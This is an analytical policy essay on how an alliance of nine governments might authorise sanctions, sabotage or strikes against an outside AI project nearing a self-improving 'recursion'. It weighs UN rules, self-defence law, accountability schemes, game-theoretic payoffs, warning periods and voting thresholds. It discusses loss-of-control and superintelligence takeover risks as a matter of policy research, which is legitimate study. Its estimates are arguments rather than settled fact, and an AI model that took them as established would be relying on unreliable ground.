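Some people think the veto is useful because it stops the Security Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) quotes the political scientist Inis Claude, who held this view and compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". Without a veto, the Council might approve a strike on a Chinese data centre and give its authority to a war between nuclear powers. But a blown fuse makes a circuit safe by cutting the current, whereas a veto would leave the AI project running, so the comparison holds only if leaving the project alone is safe.

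### Going to the General Assembly

After the Soviet delegate returned to the Security Council in 1950, the United States and its allies looked for a way to act despite his veto. In November the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets it meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the session. No permanent member can veto the Council's call because the vote is procedural.

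The Assembly can only make recommendations. Under Article 11 of the Charter, it must refer any question that requires action to the Security Council. No country would have to join an embargo the Assembly proposed, but one that wanted to join could cite the recommendation to defend its decision.

Uniting for Peace lets the General Assembly recommend armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not a mere threat to the peace. An AI project in training would be a threat at most. The Assembly could recommend inspections or a halt to chip sales, but recommending that states bomb the data centre would exceed the terms of the resolution.

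In 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an arms embargo on China, which had entered the Korean War. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. The two countries withdrew, but in large part because of American financial pressure. In March 2022, 141 countries voted to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but it did not.

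In the UN General Assembly, an important recommendation needs two thirds of the members that vote for or against it. If all 193 members did so, the alliance would need 129 votes, most of them from countries with no frontier AI of their own. Many of these countries might see the alliance's nine members as a rich countries' cartel protecting its market. That would make the vote hard to win, but winning it would be better evidence than a vote of the nine that disinterested countries found the case convincing.

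### Calling the alliance a regional body

Article 53 lets the Council use regional organisations to enforce its decisions, but forbids them to take enforcement action without its authorisation. The nine could try to present their alliance as a regional organisation, although its members would be spread over several continents and the target would not belong to it. Even if they succeeded, they would still need the Council's authorisation.

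Governments have tried to loosen that rule. American officials defended the 1962 blockade of Cuba partly by arguing that the Rio Treaty's members had only recommended it, and that a recommendation was not enforcement. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's approval, Russia proposed a resolution to condemn the attack. The Council rejected it by twelve votes to three, and some lawyers took the vote as a kind of acceptance.

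The Brookings commentary treats Kosovo as a model for regional organisations that want to authorise preventive action themselves. It points out that the Council acted late in the former Yugoslavia and failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. That record is a good reason to want an alternative. But NATO approved its own war over Kosovo, and if the nine approved their own action, they would again be judging their own case.

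### Claiming self-defence

Self-defence is the only route that needs no prior approval. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted. The state must immediately report to the Council what it has done.

Many lawyers also accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack. They trace the test for this right to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed into New York, set the ship on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

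Webster's *Caroline* test, which requires that a threat leave no moment for deliberation, is hard for an alliance that votes to meet. If nine cabinets have time to study the evidence and debate a strike, they have time to deliberate. A Fair Observer opinion piece makes a similar point about the American and Israeli attack on Iran in late February 2026, which came during nuclear talks. A more thorough procedure for obtaining consent weakens the alliance's claim under the test, unless its members agreed on the procedure long before and could complete it in hours.

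The 2026 U.S. and Israeli attack on Iran is the best recent guide to how lawyers would treat a strike on an AI project, since it too was aimed at a state that might become more dangerous later. On Just Security, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen wrote that a broad consensus was forming among international lawyers that the attack went beyond Article 51, because neither attacker had suffered an armed attack or faced an imminent one. Michael Schmitt had been open to defending Israel's June 2025 strikes as anticipatory self-defence, but even he saw no similar justification in 2026. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) disagrees, finding three separate grounds that plausibly justify the attack. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

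Middle East Eye summarised the usual requirements for imminence as clear evidence that the other side intends to attack and a narrow window in which the defender must act. An AI project might meet the second requirement if a recursion were weeks away and nobody could stop it once it began. Intent would be much harder to show, and there would be no intent to attack if the danger is that the builder will lose control.

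American officials also used an argument that would be dangerous inside an alliance, because it would let one member's decision create a legal case for every member to strike. Eliav Lieblich explains in *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (Just Security, 2026) that they called the threat to the United States imminent because Israel was about to strike and Iran would probably respond against American bases. By the same reasoning, if one of the nine governments announced that it was going to sabotage the outside project, the other eight would face imminent retaliation and each could claim a right to strike first.

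Legal writing on AI and force has mostly dealt with weapons and decisions in war. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the rules on military force for concentrating on how wars start and how armies fight them, and neglecting peacetime development, when engineers build many of the important choices into a technology. As a result, no general rule makes it unlawful to build a dangerous AI system, and a state that hasn't broken a rule is hard to punish lawfully.

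Covert sabotage might do too little damage to count as force, but it can still break the rule against intervention in another state's affairs. *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) examines both areas of law as they apply to cyber operations that could impede China's AI development. A government might plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if nothing else would avert a grave and imminent peril. But the plea fails if the act seriously harms an essential interest of the other state, and China would certainly describe its leading AI project as such an interest.

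Scher and colleagues base their Article XII on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that the speed and scale of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary for self-defence. But Buchanan and Keohane note that the Charter overrides other treaties under its Article 103.

### The High-level Panel's tests

Annan responded to the Iraq war by appointing a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, whose members included Evans. In its 2004 United Nations report, the panel accepted that states may defend themselves against an imminent attack, but rejected any right to act alone against a more distant one. "Allowing one to so act is to allow all", it wrote. The panel had no such objection to preventive force authorised by the Security Council, and thought the Council might need to act earlier than it had in the past.

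The panel proposed that the Council always apply at least five tests before it approves force.

| Test | What the nine would have to show |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | The harm is clear and grave enough to justify force, though the project has not hurt anyone yet |
| Proper purpose | They mainly want to avert the danger, whatever they would gain from losing a competitor |
| Last resort | They have explored every other option and have reasonable grounds to think it would fail |
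| Proportional means | They plan the least force that would meet the threat |
| Balance of consequences | The attack has a reasonable chance of working and would probably do no more harm than inaction |

The nine could use the same tests among themselves. The panel wanted individual governments to adopt them too, though it did not expect the tests to produce automatic agreement. According to a critique published by the Hoover Institution, the panel ignored the incentives that states respond to. UN members did not adopt the tests at their 2005 summit.

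The panel also argued that when a government cannot persuade the Council and the threat isn't imminent, there is by definition time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and to reconsider force later. This is sensible advice about most weapons programmes, because other states can still deter a country after it builds a bomb. It is much less convincing for a recursion, because the alliance may have no later chance to act.

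### Making governments pay for being wrong

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, published their proposal in the same year as the panel's report. They accept that preventive force is sometimes justified, but only within institutions that hold governments to account. Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains that they consider the Council's existing procedure too strict because one permanent member can block a justified action, and too lax because hardly anyone has to answer for an unjustified action the Council approves.

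Under the scheme, governments that want to act must first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. They present their evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the results afterwards to judge whether their claims were accurate and their force proportionate. They face penalties if the body finds against them, but if it finds that they were right, the governments that opposed them may face penalties instead, such as paying for reconstruction.

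Article 51 already requires a state to report after it acts in self-defence. As Buchanan and Keohane point out, the state writes that report itself, and nothing happens if it is unconvincing.

They also consider how a powerful state might escape the review or its penalties. It could promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggest that it place assets with a neutral holder in advance, as Iran and the United States did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member could veto a finding against itself, so the Council could agree beforehand to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, which would mean nine votes were enough. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has no similar protection against a founder blocking a finding on its own attack.

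The right penalty for false alarms would correct the bias created by profiting from an attack. In the earlier example, the nine lost only a net 1 from a false alarm, while the world lost 25. A penalty of 24 would make the nine as cautious as a disinterested judge. If the review caught only half of all false alarms, the penalty for each one caught would have to be 48.

For AI, the review would be the weak point. Inspectors in Iraq had to find out whether weapons existed, but reviewers of an attack on a data centre would have to judge whether a half-trained model would have started a recursion. They might learn a good deal from training records and saved copies of the model, but the attack might have destroyed those, and the injured state might refuse to reveal its most valuable secrets. The nine could make the review easier by recording their predictions before the attack in enough detail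 for reviewers to check.

The penalty for wrongly opposing an attack could make a government think harder before using its veto to protect a trading partner. But if the project did produce a hostile superintelligence, there might be no commission left to impose the penalty, so it would be least effective at deterring the mistake that supporters of early action fear most.

If the Security Council refused to act, Buchanan and Keohane would let governments take their case to a coalition of democratic states, which would review the action both before and after it was taken. The High-level Panel rejected such alternatives and wanted to improve the Council instead. For an AI alliance, the coalition might not be an outside body, because all nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are democracies and would probably be among the coalition's most powerful members.

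### Objections to the scheme

Steven Lee objected in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that a state must be morally liable to attack before others may attack it, and that this is hard to establish when its aggression is only expected. Buchanan and Keohane replied in "Justifying Preventive Force". Buchanan later argued, according to Banta, that preventive force can be a form of self-defence against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". That fits AI better than the idea of aggression does, because a builder who risks everyone's survival may be doing wrong without planning to attack anyone. It still matters how large the risk is and who judges it.

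David Luban worried that a general permission for preventive war would produce too many wars. Buchanan answered that this was a reason for great caution but did not show that such a war could never be justified, and that both sides were speculating about what his institutions would do. Luban had some sympathy with the institutions and objected mainly that they did not exist. They still do not, more than twenty years after the proposal.

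Richard Tuck and Nicholas Rengger doubted that powerful states would comply with a review unless it had something like the authority of a world government. Buchanan thought states would submit because they need allies and credibility. The record is mixed, since the United States accepted its allies' objections over Kosovo but invaded Iraq without the UN Security Council's authorisation. Assets held by a neutral party would help if they were valuable enough to matter to a government that believed world dominance was at stake.

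David Rodin stressed how badly even careful governments predict the course of a war, and Harold Koh argued that a state facing a distant threat has no incentive to limit its force. Buchanan replied that the prospect of a review would change those incentives. That prospect might discourage exaggeration, but a review could not provide information that nobody had.

Buchanan and Keohane have themselves turned against the coalition of democracies, at least for humanitarian intervention. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), they still held that bodies other than the Council could legitimately authorise force in some circumstances, but noted that democratic leaders answer to their own voters and may discount the harm they do to foreigners. They also expected China and Russia to treat the coalition as a hostile alliance. Excluded states might refuse the use of their airspace, form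 their own alliances and stop cooperating on other problems. An AI alliance has even more to lose from such a reaction, because it may need China's help to enforce limits on AI anywhere else.

They preferred a contract in which a democratic government authorises chosen partners in advance to intervene on its territory if someone overthrows it by force. The Council could cancel the contract with nine votes, and no member could veto the cancellation. A government could adapt the idea to AI by authorising partners to disable a data centre on its territory if it lost control of the facility. This would respect the host's consent, which none of the alliance's own voting rules do. It would help against a runaway company or a stolen model, but a government determined to build superintelligence would not sign.

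Banta's own objection concerns what happens after a preventive war. He concluded that if the 2003 invasion of Iraq had gone through institutions like those Buchanan and Keohane propose, they would probably not have reduced the harm that followed enough to make the war proportionate. His argument is mainly about wars to replace a government, and an alliance might avoid such a war by striking only a data centre. But if the target rebuilt the project in secret, the alliance would have to accept it or fight a larger war, possibly to remove the government. The original authorisation might have covered only the strike.

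## The view that attacks should not be authorised at all

If a limited strike can lead to a war that nobody authorised, one answer is to let no member, majority or outside body approve sabotage or an armed attack on an AI project. Mazarr comes closest to proposing this rule. As an alternative to MAIM, he wants the United States and China to promise formally not to preempt each other's AI progress. Most of the other arguments for the rule come from writers who do not call for a ban.

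A treaty with no clause on attacks leaves each member free to act alone. The nine governments would therefore need a clause in which they all promise not to sabotage or strike the outside project, alone or with partners.

### Whether a treaty would need force

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a treaty against building superintelligence would seldom need enforcing. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that racing is then dangerous even for the leader. Its rivals might attack before it finished. A system able to defeat great powers might escape its owner's control, and it would probably have improved too quickly for safety methods to keep up. If the owner did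 keep control, the few people running the system could seize power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs from 2024 with two sets that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), one for their own view and one for the view of people who favour racing.

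| What a state gets | Trust dilemma (2024) | Prisoner's dilemma (2025) | Trust dilemma (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of rival restraint above which holding back pays | 1 in 9 | None | 1 in 3 |

On the 2024 numbers, a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. Even inspections that are far from perfect could therefore sustain a treaty.

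The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs assigned to each outcome, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for a mutual race because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because a lead might not bring dominance. After both changes, racing is still never worse than holding back. They get a trust dilemma only by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because they expect deterrence to reduce the remaining risks. A ban on attacks would remove some of that deterrence.

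One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples also shows how easily restraint could fail. Suppose the US sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the US considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. To change that decision, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, or the other dangers of racing would have to outweigh the difference.

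Katzke and Futerman reject Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They write that once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". But this relies on the data centre's builder fearing an attack, and the builder would be less afraid if every other government had credibly promised not to attack. Their argument is a better reason to expect governments to use force rarely than to forbid them from using it.

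They also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, because such a project would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make this harder. Commercial coding agents also make the two harder to tell apart.

The nine governments face a more immediate difficulty because they are building advanced AI themselves. If they tell the outside project to stop while their own continues, they are asking that project's government to accept the payoff of zero. The trust dilemma supports a treaty that also restrains the joint project, but gives little support to an alliance that wants to be the only builder.

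### When the target has nuclear weapons

Even if a treaty had to be backed by force, the alliance might be unable to use force safely against a nuclear power. Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller strike might leave much of the programme running and still start a war.

Nobody knows how a nuclear power would respond to a small strike. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes states' red lines on AI as unclear, and suggests that much will depend on how heavily their armed forces rely on it. If the outside project's data centre also ran military logistics, its government could easily mistake an attack on a training run for the start of a wider war.

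Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this danger could grow as developers improve their security. If hackers and saboteurs can no longer get in, missiles are the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps after the rival had started to hide its work. Deterrence also requires every important government to know that the others consider such projects intolerable, and some may not know this.

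They still don't reject deterrence, because a race would also make nuclear war more likely, for example by helping each side find the other's missiles and submarines, and because deterrence might buy time for safety research. They can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, so they leave open whether governments should pursue deterrence.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the danger of nuclear war may not stop leaders from attacking a rival whose AI is visibly improving itself. They name Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as a place where an AI race could turn an existing dispute into a war. Governments could also be quick to attack if they fear for their nuclear arsenals. James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures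 could protect an arsenal even from superintelligence. Even so, a government could attack merely because it believes its weapons are vulnerable.

Katzke and Futerman explain how an attack could look rational. The attacker might expect a strike using hackers or conventional weapons to stay limited, because the victim would not want a nuclear war either. If the attacker otherwise faced permanent subjection, the risk could seem worth taking. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war.

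This creates a problem for their hopes of a treaty, because the leaders who understand superintelligence well enough to want a treaty also have the most reason to attack if it fails. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push states towards such a war. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper finds that the AI race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Briefing the nine cabinets thoroughly could therefore make them both keener on a treaty and more willing to attack.

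The nuclear argument does not apply to a company in a small country that no nuclear power protects. The alliance could ban attacks only on nuclear-armed states and their allies, but developers would then have a reason to move there, and governments with AI projects would have another reason to seek nuclear weapons. A general ban avoids those incentives, but it also rules out attacks where they would be least dangerous.

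### Making rivals less afraid

Governments could also try to reduce the fear that leads to attacks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baum and colleagues' suggestion that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This reverses MAIM, since the threat would protect AI projects. Mazarr likewise wants a secure ability to retaliate, and data centres that are hardened, dispersed and partly concealed. But concealment would undermine the treaty Katzke and Futerman hope for, because its inspectors would depend on large data centres being easy to see.

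The United States might instead convince its rivals that it would never use advanced AI to threaten their existence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it could do so. The promise would have to hold even if American power grew so much that today's penalties for breaking it no longer mattered, and even if a different government, or the same one with new ambitions, held that power.

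They model this as a game between a state about to gain dominance and a rival deciding whether to attack first. An aggressive government would gain *V* by using its dominance and lose *m* by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to make *m* that large. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would willingly spend the same sum to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

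| Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Helps negotiations and shows how rivals see American intentions, but private assurances are cheap and can't do the job alone |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | A useful signal, but developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably |
| Chip-level limits on threatening capabilities | May take several years to develop, and a model good at general research could still help to design weapons |
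| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Weak alone, since rivals may not know the record or trust it to last |
| Rules on how the government uses its AI | Add a small cost to breaking the promise |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Could reassure rivals, but could also warn them that new weapons are coming |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Raises the political cost of an attack, if the law also covers brief attacks without troops |
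| Assets in escrow, which the United States forfeits if it breaks its promise | One of the more promising signals, but the sum may have to be enormous, and a dominant United States might take it back |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Could rule out a first strike, if rivals could verify them and they made up enough of the arsenal |
| Automatic shutdown of key American assets after a first strike | Creates a real penalty, but an enemy might trigger it falsely and Washington might build replacements |

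Patell and Guest call the last three speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. If rivals were sure that the United States was about to gain dominance and would use it against them, even a combination of measures would probably fail without technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if, as is more likely, rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible and what the United States would do with it. Some reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

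The escrow idea would suit a joint project fairly well. The nine could keep many of their chips in a neutral country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if any member attacked. Placing data centres in one another's territory, as Forethought proposes, protects the members from the United States but does little to reassure an outsider. The outsider would also have to trust nine governments and all their successors. Patell and Guest consider only American promises in detail and leave joint ones to later research.

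This helps only if the outside project is racing because its government fears what the nine will do with their own AI. None of it would stop a builder motivated by ambition.

### A builder that expects to win

The obvious reply is that a ban without force fails against a government that expects to win, since it might sign the treaty, wait for the others to stop, and then build. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post that disputes the case for racing, quotes an opponent who thinks compliance with any treaty "would be near-impossible to enforce". If the value of racing alone in the 2024 payoffs is raised from 2 to 11, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

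*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) supports part of this reply. It models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. They are more likely to accelerate when the gain from being first exceeds the risks they perceive, and cooperation becomes more stable when they perceive greater risks. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI, so it cannot represent a treaty under which neither does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

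The disagreement is therefore largely about what leaders believe, and some evidence could help settle it. A serious loss of control, or convincing tests that predicted one, would make winning look less attractive. So would proof that a lead doesn't last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing their models, so a winner might not stay ahead for long. Trial inspections could show whether a hidden project would escape notice. A government that professed restraint but refused to admit inspectors or slow its own work would give others reason to doubt its sincerity.

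The evidence from leaders' words and actions is mixed so far. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The alliance might therefore be led by the government that talks most as if it expects to win.

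The reply is also a weaker argument for attacks than it is an objection to a ban. A builder that expects to win would probably ignore a threat of sabotage too, so the power to attack would help the nine only if an attack worked.

### Whether sanctions would remain

A ban on attacks could still allow sanctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an agreement would need very strong enforcement, possibly against quite small violations, and they suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. They doubt that limited enforcement would make war more likely if the parties had agreed to it, but the outside project's government has not agreed. The American oil embargo of 1941 helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war, and a government that believed its survival depended on AI might see a chip embargo the same way.

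The treaty would have to define sanctions carefully. Refusing to sell chips is clearly a sanction, but remotely disabling chips the builder has already bought looks much more like sabotage.

If attacks were banned, sanctions would be the only penalty the alliance had left, so it would matter more who had to approve them. If approval had to be unanimous, any one of the nine governments could block them. A two-thirds vote, or a snapback that five governments could stop, would fit this view better.

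The members would also have to decide early. An embargo does not remove chips from a data centre, so it would do little against a project that already had enough of them and was only months from a recursion. To make a difference, the nine members would probably have to vote while a project was still buying equipment, when the evidence that it was dangerous would be weaker.

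## How fast and how accurately each rule decides

The nine governments can vote early on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. How hard that choice is depends on the warning period, which is the time between the first credible report of a dangerous project and the last day they could still stop it.

### How much warning an alliance would get

Rivals get some warning before a recursion starts, and how much more they get depends on how long the recursion takes. Abecassis argued in 2025 that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond once they saw it begin. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time for sabotage.

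They may disagree less than this suggests. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which Abecassis co-wrote later that year, says AI systems doing their own research might produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". Days or weeks could be the fast end of the range, but a cautious alliance would still have to plan for it.

The length of a recursion also affects how good the evidence can be. If a recursion takes a year, the nine can wait until it has clearly begun. If it takes a week, they have to decide before it starts, based on a forecast of what the builder is about to do.

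The best recent evidence on the pace of AI research comes from one American company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

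If the acceleration feeds on itself, the warning period could be short. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra estimates that AI must be making the researchers' own work about ten times faster to double the overall pace, because computing power limits how many ideas they can test and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the outside project were moving as fast as Anthropic, its models would improve as much during one month of debate among the nine as they once did in two months.

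The doubling is far from certain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even with this access, it was hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. About a week later, it said in an amended securities filing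 that it had met that threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Governments watching a foreign laboratory would see much less than METR did. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the abilities that matter most here are getting harder to measure.

An alliance with a lead would also get some warning from its own work, because it would learn what a new capability could do before the outside project reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts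 the average gap since January at four months, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer one for hacking.

These figures suggest that an alliance including the leading American companies would be three to six months ahead of developers like these. The lead might be longer, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out. But the outside project may have private models too. An alliance of middle powers would probably have no lead, and the project that alarmed it might well be American.

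### How long governments have taken

Governments have sometimes agreed to use force within days. The table shows the number of days between an event that made each threat clear and the decision to act. It also lists the deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Case | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | North Korea invades the South, 25 June | The Security Council recommends military help, 27 June | 2 |
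| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq invades, 2 August | The Council orders an embargo, 6 August | 4 |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq invades, 2 August | The Council authorises force, 29 November | 119 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Killings in the village of Račak, 15 January | NATO authorises Solana to start air strikes, 30 January | 15 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Killings in the village of Račak, 15 January | Solana orders the strikes, 23 March | 67 |
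| Osirak | France agrees to nuclear cooperation with Iraq, November 1975 | Israel's cabinet approves an attack, October 1980 | About 1,800 |
| Draft treaty | One party raises a concern about another | The accused party acknowledges it | 1.5 |
| Draft treaty | One party raises a concern about another | The accused party explains itself | 5 |
| Draft treaty | The Executive Council calls an inspection | Inspectors get access to the site | 1 |

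The quickest decisions followed invasions that everyone could see. In Korea, President Truman had also ordered American aircraft and ships into action before the Council's vote on 27 June. In Kosovo, NATO could move quickly in January because it had approved orders for air strikes the previous October.

The Council took 119 days to authorise force over Kuwait, but the United States needed much of that time to move an army to the Gulf. The nine could also prepare an operation while they debated whether to launch it, though news of the preparations might leak.

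Iraq's Osirak reactor is the case most like an AI project, because Iraq had not yet attacked anyone with what it was building. Israel decided alone, but its cabinet still took about five years to decide because an unfinished reactor was not an urgent threat. We can therefore infer little about how soon a government will act from the fact that it is free to act alone.

A group can decide faster than its leading member. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and deliberated in secret for six days. The other members of the Rio Treaty backed him on 23 October, one day after he announced the blockade. Kennedy later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. If the nine had a week, they might do well to use most of it to deliberate.

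The deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty are short by the standards of arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days to explain itself. The draft gives it five, and Scher and colleagues think even that may be too long. They hope short deadlines will make members willing to wait for a ruling before attacking. But the draft sets no deadline for the Executive Council to reach a ruling, and a government outside the treaty would not have to answer.

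If an accused government used its full five days and then its full 24 hours, inspectors could reach the site in six days, plus however long the Council took to agree. They would then have to interpret what they found. METR needed 11 weeks at a cooperating company and was still unsure. Inspectors looking only for a large unauthorised training run would have an easier job, but if they had to judge how close the project was to a recursion, studying the evidence might take longer than all the voting.

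### What each extra vote costs in time

A stricter rule is slower because the alliance has to wait for more reluctant governments. Suppose all nine would eventually agree to act. Each decides independently, takes ten days on average, and has the same chance of deciding on each day until it does. The first would agree after about a day on average, the fifth after 7.5 days, the sixth after 10, and the last after 28.

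| Votes needed | Average wait | Chance of enough votes within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 days | 99.8% |
| 5 | 7.5 days | 51% |
| 6 | 10 days | 26% |
| 9 | 28 days | 0.2% |

With three months' warning, all nine governments would almost always agree in time, so speed would be a poor argument against unanimity. With a week's warning, even a simple majority would agree too late about half the time. Real governments would hurry if they knew they had only a week, and a treaty could give them a deadline, as NATO's silence procedure does. Neither would help a government that legally had to wait for its parliament.

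### The unilateralist's curse

Letting any member act alone is the fastest rule, but it also makes mistaken attacks more likely. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who want the same outcome but judge separately whether an act would do good. If any of them can carry it out alone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic one approves.

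In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless, and it becomes more likely as the group grows.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgement before they act. A government that is free to attack alone should therefore ask why eight partners with similar information have not done so. It can show them any evidence they have not seen, but if they have seen it all and remain unconvinced, their doubt is a reason to think again.

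A veto creates the opposite problem. The alliance acts only if its most doubtful member agrees, so one member's mistaken doubt is enough to protect a dangerous project.

Suppose each of the nine is wrongly alarmed by a harmless project 10 per cent of the time and rightly alarmed by a dangerous one 80 per cent of the time. They judge independently, and each votes for an attack only if it is alarmed. The chance that at least one of them is alarmed by a harmless project is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 per cent. The chance that all nine recognise a dangerous one is 0.8⁹, or 13 per cent, so under unanimity they miss 87 per cent of dangerous projects.

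| Votes needed | Harmless projects attacked | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.00005% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.002% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 8.6% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% |

The rules in the middle do well because nine separate judgements contain much more information than one. Rules that let any one member act, or any one member block action, use little of that information. The Security Council, where all five permanent members have to agree, would miss 67 per cent of dangerous projects if its members judged this accurately, even if none of them voted to protect a friend. A ban on attacks would prevent every false alarm, but it would leave dangerous projects running unless sanctions stopped them.

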